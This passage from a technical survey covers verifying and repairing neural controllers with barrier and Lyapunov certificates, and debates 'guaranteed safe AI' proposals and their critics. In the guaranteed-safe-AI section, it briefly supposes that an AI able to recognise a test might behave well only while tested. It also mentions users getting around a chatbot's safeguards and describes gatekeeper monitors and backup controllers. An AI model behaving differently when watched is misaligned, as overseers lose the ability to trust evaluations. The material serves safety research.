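$$\alpha B_{\text{new}}(x') \le \lambda B(x) \ \text{ on entering}, \qquad B(x') \le \alpha\lambda' B_{\text{new}}(x) \ \text{ on leaving},$$

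where $\lambda$ is the old certificate's factor. They verify each inequality by comparing the highest possible value on the left with the lowest possible value on the right.

For example, let both factors be 0.5. Suppose $B$ is never below −4 just before a trajectory enters, and $B_{\text{new}}$ is at most −1 just after. The first inequality then requires $-\alpha \le -2$, so $\alpha$ must be at least 2. Suppose also that $B_{\text{new}}$ is never below −3 just before a trajectory leaves, and $B$ is at most −6 just after. The second inequality then requires $-6 \le -1.5\alpha$, so $\alpha$ can be at most 4. Any scale between 2 and 4 joins the certificates. If the lower limit had exceeded the upper one, the check would have rejected the repair even though the simpler condition held.

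To find the crossing states, the method computes which states the system can reach, a computation that barrier certificates normally avoid. Reachability tools usually follow a system for a limited number of steps, so the guarantee holds for unlimited time only if the computed sets also contain all later crossings. When several obstacles appear one after another, the method repairs a separate box for each. The proof then assumes that no single step leads from one repaired box into another. If obstacles are too close together for this to hold, the method has to treat them as one large obstacle.

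### How much time the repair saved

The tests used a pendulum, a car that has to climb a hill, and two systems from lecture notes on nonlinear control. Each system received five new obstacles, one at a time, at random positions. The comparison method, global retraining, trained a new policy and certificate from scratch for the whole state space, with a limit of two hours. All times are in seconds.

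| System | Original certificate | Global retraining, first obstacle | Local repair, first obstacle | Local repair, each later obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First textbook system | 617 | 1,516.3 | 67.9 | 14 to 15 |
| Second textbook system | 685 | 1,309.5 | 50.1 | 11 to 54 |
| Mountain car | 796 | 1,114.0 | 321.6 | 28 to 29 |
| Pendulum | 1,260 | Failed | 932.3 | 83 to 86 |

Local repair succeeded in all 20 cases, while global retraining failed in 17, including every case with more than one new obstacle. Lv and colleagues report that local repair was 17.3 times faster on average where retraining succeeded, but that average covers only three cases, with speedups from 3.5 to 26 times. The total time for those three cases fell by a factor of nine.

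Part of the saving comes from working in a small box. Lv and colleagues also timed the third stage alone in the same three cases, and it took 173 to 222 seconds, six to seven times faster than global retraining. The linear program saves more time, but mainly after the first repair. It failed on the first obstacle in all four systems, then succeeded without help on 15 of the 16 later ones, in 9 to 15 seconds each. For these later obstacles, it started from the certificate of the previous repair. On the car and the pendulum, the first two stages never succeeded when they started from the original global certificate, so the method had to train one local certificate from scratch before it could reuse it elsewhere.

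The size of the box also matters. At 60% of the default expansion, all three stages failed on every system, and at 140% the linear program failed on every system.

The comparison method is probably weaker than it needed to be. It discarded the old weights, so the experiment does not show how well retraining both networks globally from those weights would have worked. Lv and colleagues did try two higher learning rates for global retraining, with 20 runs for each case, and every run timed out.

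After five obstacles, the repaired policies earned 16.2% less reward on average than the originals. Some of this loss may be unavoidable, since a policy that goes around obstacles may take longer to reach its goal.

An alternative to repair is a shield, a program that monitors the policy while it runs and overrides actions that look unsafe. A shield avoids the repair but adds computation to every run. On the first textbook system with one new obstacle, shielding took 270 seconds of computation over 200 runs, while the repair took 68 seconds once, so repairing takes less total computation after about 50 runs. If the obstacle will be gone after a few runs, the shield takes less.

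In all these cases, the old proof still holds outside the box because neither the policy nor the dynamics changed there. Ordinary training rarely limits its changes to one region, so the old certificate would first need a full recheck. If the recheck failed only in a small region, this kind of repair might still be enough.

### Repair by monitoring the running system

A verifier needs a model of the dynamics, which is sometimes unavailable. Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, assume only that they can run the system and observe it. During these runs, a monitor records each state at which the system is unsafe or a certificate condition fails. The learner then retrains both networks on the recorded states. To check the condition on the barrier's rate of change, the monitor divides the change in the barrier's value between two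 observations by the time between them.

A second version of the monitor estimates how soon a violation could happen and records states where one may be close. An ordinary safety monitor, by contrast, reacts only once the system has reached an unsafe state, which may be several seconds after the mistake.

In the main test, a delivery drone flew among 1,024 others. Its networks took as input the drone's eight state variables and the states of the eight nearest drones. Yu and colleagues started from a policy and barrier function trained with an earlier method, monitored 1,000 runs, retrained, and measured the result on 50 more runs.

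| Monitor | States recorded | Share of time safe | Share of time the barrier's change condition holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before repair) | – | 93.99% | 45.38% |
| Safety only | 878 | 96.61% | – |
| Safety and certificate | 548 | 99.13% | 90.66% |
| Predictive, fewest states | 146 | 99.06% | 90.11% |

Monitoring the certificate's conditions produced a safer policy than monitoring safety alone, and used fewer recorded states. States where a certificate condition fails are therefore useful training data even before the certificate proves anything.

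Repairing the pair still does not prove it correct. The change condition failed about 9% of the time on the test runs. Even if the monitor had recorded no violations, it would have checked only finitely many states, and without a model there is no way to bound what happens between them. The 99.13% safety figure is the share of time spent outside the unsafe set, not the share of runs that stayed safe, so a two-minute flight would include about one second in the unsafe set on average.

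Yu and colleagues say that their method gives no guarantee and that retraining could in principle make a policy worse, though they never saw this happen. They recommend starting from a policy that is already safe at least 90% of the time. For a ship steering among 32 others, where the policy was already almost always safe, they repaired only the certificate. Violations became much rarer after a first round of 15,000 monitored runs, and the researchers ran a second round with 20,000 more. Where a model of the system exists, monitoring could supply counterexamples before the verifier runs, including some that come from errors in the model.

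### Reusing the verifier's earlier work

Research on incremental verification tries to make the second check of a network cheaper than the first.

*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool that stores the tree of splits from a branch-and-bound proof. When the network's weights change, IVAN starts from the final pieces of the old tree instead of the undivided problem. The old splits are still a valid way to divide the problem, so the verifier only has to compute new bounds on each piece. In the paper's worked example, a fresh proof computes bounds for nine nodes, while a proof that starts from the old tree's final pieces computes them for five. IVAN also removes splits that helped little the first time, which reduces the number to three.

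When a verifier splits each piece in two, its search tree has almost twice as many nodes as final pieces. Starting from the final pieces of an earlier run therefore saves at most about half the work if a fresh run would make the same splits. Larger savings require better splits. In the best single case, pruning the tree from 345 nodes to 28 made the check 43 times faster.

Overall, IVAN was 2.4 times faster than a fresh check on image classifiers and 3.8 times faster on networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. The changes in those tests were small, only rounding the weights to 16 or 8 bits. Ugare and colleagues also randomly changed every weight in five image classifiers. A speed-up below 1 means reusing the old tree made the check slower.

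| Size of the change to each weight | Speed-up, lowest to highest | Networks on which reuse was slower |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.29 to 1.97 | 0 of 5 |
| 5% | 0.57 to 1.57 | 1 of 5 |
| 10% | 0.57 to 1.05 | 4 of 5 |

*Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) adapts the stored proof of each branch in a similar way, and the benefit is also expected to depend on the size of the modification. Batching therefore has a second drawback, because after 100 updates the policy may have changed so much that little of the old tree is worth keeping.

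*Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) improves on IVAN when the new network violates the property, but only matches it when the property holds. In a training loop, this would help in the early rounds, where most checks end with a counterexample. The final check would gain less because it has to cover the whole input region.

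*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that records combinations of active and inactive ReLUs that cannot occur in any violation. It skips them in later checks, which made verification up to 1.9 times faster. The combinations remain valid only for the same network and a narrower question, so they cannot be reused after the policy changes. They could help with the search for the largest verifiable level $\rho$, which checks the same networks repeatedly, because a combination ruled out at one level is also ruled out at every lower level.

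It is uncertain whether these speed-ups carry over to closed loops. Ugare et al. and Elsaleh et al. measured them on properties of single networks, while a decrease condition depends on the policy, the dynamics and the certificate together. Reusing an earlier division of the state space into boxes should still work, since the division remains valid however the networks change. Certified training saved time by passing its boxes to the verifier, which is some indirect evidence, but those boxes came from training the same pair rather than from an older policy.

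Even if the factor of 2.4 carried over and all 15 minutes were spent on verification, 1,000 separate recertifications would take more than four days.

### Keeping proved properties during retraining

The learner can also try to keep the old proof valid while it trains. Pham and Sun (2024), in *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression*, store the upper and lower bounds on every neuron that proved each property of a network. They then protect the properties in three ways:

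- They draw extra training samples from the inputs that each property covers, and label them with the old network's outputs.
- They penalise neurons that leave their stored bounds on those inputs.
- If a property still fails a new check, they adjust the biases until the neurons are back within their bounds, which they may first widen as far as the property allows.

After ordinary retraining, 5 of 42 collision-avoidance networks lost their verified property, and two image classifiers lost all 25 of theirs. With the protections, every property still held. The extra samples accounted for most of this improvement, and only one network needed its biases adjusted. The protections made training 7% longer on photographs and about 1% longer on handwritten digits.

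Pham and Sun also retrained each image classifier four times in succession, with two new image classes each time. All 25 properties survived every round. Accuracy fell sharply, to 34% on the digits, mostly because the network forgot the classes from the middle rounds. When the learner kept a fifth of the old data, accuracy on the digits was 89.5%, against 90.1% without the protections. On photographs the gap was wider, 33.8% against 45.8%, but the unprotected network kept only 8 of its 25 properties.

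These properties are much easier to preserve than a decrease condition, because most of them concern tiny neighbourhoods of 25 chosen images, while a decrease condition has to hold over a whole region of states. Part of the idea could still transfer, since a proof based on interval arithmetic covers every action within the range that the verifier computed for a box. If the verifier stored those ranges, the proof would also hold for any new policy whose actions stayed within them in every box. Checking this would require bounding only the policy network, not the dynamics, the noise or the certificate.

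### Experiments with repeated policy updates

Most of this evidence comes from changing the environment, specification or training data, not from continuing to train a policy on the same task.

| Experiment | What changed | Changes in a row | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lutz and colleagues | Dynamics in one room | 1 | Noisy closed loop |
| Lv and colleagues | Obstacles | 5 | Closed loop |
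| Yu and colleagues | Both networks, or only the certificate | 1 or 2 | No proof |
| Ugare and colleagues | Weights, by rounding or at random | 1 | One network |
| Pham and Sun | Training data | Up to 4 | One network |
| Anisimov and colleagues | Task, with many policy updates | 1 new task | Safe actions in a grid world |

Anisimov and colleagues address the problem of repeated updates most closely, because their certified box of policy weights covers every later update. If a similar box could be certified for a decrease condition, it could save time even if certifying it took 100 times as long as an ordinary recertification. That would be 25 hours, a tenth of the time for 1,000 separate recertifications. But the box might be too small to be useful, because the interval bounds used to certify it become looser with every layer of the network, which limits how large it can be.

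Each new requirement can also leave less room to change the weights. *Provably Safe Model Updates* computes a separate box for each task and keeps the weights inside the intersection of these boxes. Training can continue because the current weights always lie in the intersection, but the intersection never grows as tasks are added.

For neural policy-certificate pairs, the closest measurement is the time per round of the training loop, since each round changes the policy and then checks the result. In the unsuccessful runs that Žikelić and colleagues report, a round took 18 to 26 minutes on average on systems with two state variables. The loop was changing those policies to satisfy a certificate rather than to earn more reward. A direct test would keep training a certified policy on its task and record how often the old certificate passes a recheck, how often retraining from the old weights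 repairs it, and how long the recheck and retraining take. None of these papers reports those figures.

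## What a verified pair does and does not guarantee

A verified policy-certificate pair guarantees that the real system meets the specification (for a RASM, with probability at least $p$) if three conditions hold: the controller computes exactly the verified policy, the system behaves like the model of its dynamics and noise, and it starts in the region that the certificate covers. The verifier does not check these conditions, which must be established for each machine through measurement and engineering. If any of them is false, the proof is still correct, but its guarantee does not apply to that machine.

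### Correct proofs, failing systems

The system $x_{t+1} = 1.5x_t + u_t$ with the policy $u = -x$ halves the state at every step, and $V(x) = |x|$ proves that it converges to zero. Suppose the real controller takes one step to compute its action, so it responds to the previous state. The closed loop becomes $x_{t+1} = 1.5x_t - x_{t-1}$. If the state has been at 1 for two steps, it moves to 0.5, −0.25, −0.875 and −1.06, and keeps oscillating forever between about −1.07 and 1.07. The network has the same weights that the verifier checked, but the verifier assumed that the policy acts on the current state. A biased sensor, or a chip that rounds the weights to 8 bits, also changes the policy.

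The model of the dynamics can be wrong too. With a heavier load, the same system might multiply the state by 2.1 instead of 1.5, and the state would then grow by 10% per step under $u = -x$. Mistakes about the noise are harder to notice. In the loop $x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + w_t$, where $w_t$ is +1 or −1, an endless run of +1s has probability zero because the draws are independent. A real wind may blow from one side for an hour and keep the state near 2 for that time.

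Timing is also part of the model. For $\dot x = x + u$ with $u = -30x$, the function $V(x) = x^2$ proves rapid convergence if the action is updated continuously. A computer that updates the action ten times a second multiplies the state by about −2.05 between updates, so the real system diverges.

Abate notes that models of physical systems with digital parts often have hidden variables and imprecisely known parameters, and that engineers may know only the inputs and outputs of an AI component. The checking step, however, relies on full knowledge of the model, so if one of the model's equations is a guess, the proof depends on that guess being correct.

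A specification can leave out something that matters. A RASM's guarantee ends when the system reaches its target, so a robot can reach its charging dock as proved and then fall down the stairs. A discrete-time barrier certificate constrains the state only at the time steps. A drone flying at 10 metres per second with a step of 0.1 seconds travels one metre per step, so it could hit a wall 20 centimetres thick even though no state in the model's trajectory lies inside the wall.

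The last condition is that the state must stay inside the region. The toy system with the cubic term, $1.5x + 0.5x^3 + u$, converges under $u = -x$ from every state between −1 and 1. If someone bumps the machine and moves the state from 0.9 to 1.1, the state then grows without bound. The proof does not cover this case because the model does not include bumps.

### Correct checks of the wrong statement

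A verifier can also check every inequality correctly when those inequalities are not enough to prove the stated theorem. Lyapunov's theorem assumes that the target is an equilibrium, so the policy must output the action that holds the system there. Li and colleagues report that two published continuous-time methods fail to meet this condition: the path-following controller of Chang and colleagues described earlier, and a 2024 method by Wang and Fazlyab. They found nothing in the 2024 method that enforces the condition, and when they tested the networks released with it, none met the condition. On two systems where the correct action at the origin is zero, the policies output 0.3733 and −0.0633.

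The first of these systems behaves like a frictionless cart, with the action as the force. If the cart were at rest on its target, the controller would push it away with a force of 0.3733. If the push weakened by one unit for each unit of distance, the only place the cart could come to rest would be about 0.37 away from the target.

A check that excludes a neighbourhood of the target can miss a controller that makes the system settle near the target instead of at it. In the one-dimensional system, the policy $u = -x + 0.05$ makes the state settle at 0.1 instead of zero. If the verifier excludes the states within 0.2 of zero, it correctly finds that $|x|$ falls at every remaining state, but the system still does not converge to zero.

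This check proves only that the state keeps coming back to within 0.2 of zero, not even the weaker claim that it eventually stays there. For example, a policy that outputs $-x$ outside this neighbourhood and 0.5 everywhere inside it passes the check. Under this policy, a state at 0.1 jumps to 0.65, returns through 0.325 to 0.1625, and jumps out again.

Li and colleagues deal with this by excluding a sublevel set of $V$ instead of a box. They choose two levels $c_1 < c_2$ and verify that $V$ decreases wherever its value lies between them. In continuous time, a state that enters the inner set cannot leave through this layer. In discrete time, a state could jump over the layer, so the verifier must also check steps that start inside the excluded set.

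The excluded sets in their experiments took up less than 0.1% of the certified region's volume, but a set with a small volume can still be wide. With four state variables, a set with the same shape as the region and 0.1% of its volume is about 18% as wide as the region.

The state can leave the box-shaped domain even while $V$ decreases, so the edge needs its own condition. Li and colleagues require the velocity to point inwards wherever the certified set touches the edge.

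Another mismatch is that the theorems use real numbers, while controllers and many verifiers use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that conclusions about neural networks become "completely irrelevant" if they treat floating-point numbers as real ones.

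A certificate with a margin can tolerate some rounding error in the controller. If rounding changes the action by at most 0.000001 and the certificate tolerates changes of up to 0.01, the proof still holds. But this requires a proven bound on the rounding error, and a steep certificate, such as a RASM for a high required probability, tolerates less error. Rounding inside the verifier is a separate danger, since it can turn a bound slightly below zero into one slightly above.

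### Guaranteed-safe AI

Some researchers want guarantees of the same form for much more capable systems. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of designs with three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, including what the modellers are unsure of.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
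- A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the AI meets the specification in that model.

For a neural controller, the world model consists of the dynamics and the noise, and the specification might be a target set and an unsafe set. Dalrymple and colleagues rank versions of the world model, the specification and the verifier by how much safety they would give. A verified RASM fits level 9 of 10 on their verifier scale, which requires a sound bound on the probability of failure. Its specification fits only level 3 of 7, which covers hand-written rules for limited properties. They describe writing specifications as routine in controller design. They suggest that ideas from verified inductive synthesis, the field that CEGIS belongs to, can help train AI components with guarantees.

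The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work in this direction through a £59 million programme, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. The programme's original goal, set out in its 2024 thesis, was to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through verifying "gatekeepers". In the second version of the thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, programme director Ammann (2026) writes that timely international agreement on this has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

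In the new plan, Ammann lists reach-avoid supermartingales and control barrier functions among the kinds of evidence that the programme's tools should be able to express. For systems such as a neural network that keeps a power grid stable, where a closed-form proof may be intractable, the thesis calls neural certificates "a promising alternative approach". The tools are meant to store certificates next to the models they certify and to feed counterexamples into the next round of search. ARIA's *Funded projects* includes a project on supermartingale certificates for temporal logic.

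In measurements, jointly trained pairs have often taken more work to verify than to train, whereas Ammann favours certificates on the grounds that checking one takes far less work than finding it. For example, Yang and colleagues' pair for a planar quadrotor took much longer to verify than to train.

The main argument for extending the approach to more capable systems is that testing has limits. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that testers evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. An AI that can recognise a test might also behave well only while being tested. A proof covers every case within its scope, and nobody has to trust or understand the AI that produced an output, because the verifier rejects any output it cannot prove safe. Engineers could also reuse a world model and a specification for many AI systems, which would spread the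 cost of building them.

### Objections and replies

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs concern symbols, not the world. Engineers used formal verification to show that the Perseverance Mars lander's onboard software would not fail from its own bugs, but this proved nothing about the landing. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk. Hatfield-Dodds argues that a world model only moves the problem, because someone must then show that the model matches reality. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes guaranteed safety by design among its research topics, but also says that formally guaranteed world models remain challenging to construct.

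Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a model at least makes them explicit. A model can also include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a policy proved safe for $n$ steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. If $\epsilon$ is one in a million and there are 100 steps per second, this bound is about 70% after an hour and tends to zero over time. So a certificate that covers unlimited time in the model may give useful assurance about the real system only for a limited time.

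Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives a better answer, which is that the model does not have to be exact as long as it is broad enough to include whatever the real system does. If the multiplier in the one-dimensional example lies anywhere between 1.3 and 1.7, the policy $u = -x$ multiplies the state by between 0.3 and 0.7, and $|x|$ is a valid certificate for the whole range. But if the model is too broad, a certificate may no longer exist. Once the range is 2 or more wide, no policy can bring the state closer to zero in every case. No proof can establish that the true multiplier lies in the range, so someone has to measure it. For this reason Ammann, like Dalrymple and colleagues, wants a monitor that compares the model with incoming data and hands control to a backup when the data do not fit the model.

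The two sides differ most clearly over machines that synthesise DNA. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a whole human body for years, when a leading simulation in 2022 covered a single minimal cell for 20 minutes. In reply, Ammann proposes a narrower test that would flag any sequence whose proteins could help a virus enter human cells, though it would also flag some useful gene therapies. The prediction this test needs is very difficult but not hopeless. However, the test does not deal with Dickson's other example, in which the sequence does harm after gene editing inserts it into a cell.

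Specifications are the second point of dispute. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves explain why it is hard to specify that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on countless facts about the world, people disagree about borderline cases, and a system that optimises hard for a simpler substitute may satisfy it in ways nobody wanted. Dickson's example is a genuine photograph that misleads when shown out of context.

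Ammann's answer is to specify which states a system may not enter and treat the task as a reach-avoid problem. This works for a power grid or a supply chain, but Ammann agrees it is not a promising way to build safe chatbots. Dalrymple and colleagues add that AI could propose specifications and find cases where two of them differ. This would help people notice gaps, but they would still have to decide what they want.

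Hatfield-Dodds also objects that modern networks are far too large to verify, and counts a model with a few billion parameters as very small. The certificate network that Žikelić and colleagues used for the pendulum has about 17,000 weights, so a two-billion-parameter model is more than 100,000 times larger. The full stability proofs described earlier only cover systems with up to about eight state variables, and nobody has a comparably short description of everything a language model might respond to.

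One option is to leave the large network unverified and check each action it proposes. Ammann describes a design in which an advanced controller may act only if a simpler backup controller could still recover afterwards. A verified pair could serve as the backup. In the toy system with the cubic term, $u = -x$ recovers from every state between −1 and 1. Suppose the state is 0.6. If the advanced controller proposes an action of −0.3, the next state would be 0.708, which is within that range, so the action is allowed. If it proposes 0.2, the next state would be 1.208, so the backup acts instead and moves the state to 0.408.

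This answers the objection about size, since the check is the same whether the advanced controller has a thousand weights or a trillion. It also makes use of the guarantee over short periods that Dickson dismissed as the best one could hope for. But the backup still needs a certificate over the same state space, so the limit on the number of state variables remains, and the guarantee now depends on the model that predicts the next state.

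Dickson also asks how anyone can know that the machine in front of them is the one in the proof. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. These measures could detect a swapped network but would not detect the delayed action or the biased sensor from the earlier examples.

### Why cheaper proofs do not settle the matter

Dickson accepted in 2024 that AI would probably help prove theorems, but expected it to help much less with models and specifications. AI has since greatly reduced the work of proving properties of software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries, a kind of work that used to take experts years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry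 Points* (2026), these guarantees are conditional too, applying only to particular entry points, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a model of the processor and operating system.

Software runs on processors that engineers build to follow a written specification, so a model of a processor can be almost exact, whereas the equations a neural controller is verified against, such as those for a drone in the wind, are an estimate. The main obstacle to software proofs was the years of expert labour they needed, which AI can replace. For controllers, the main obstacle is the number of regions to check, which grows exponentially with the number of state variables. An AI that writes proofs quickly does not by itself reduce that number, but it could still help by finding certificates that are easier to check, designing better verifiers, or proving that a verifier's own code handles rounding correctly.
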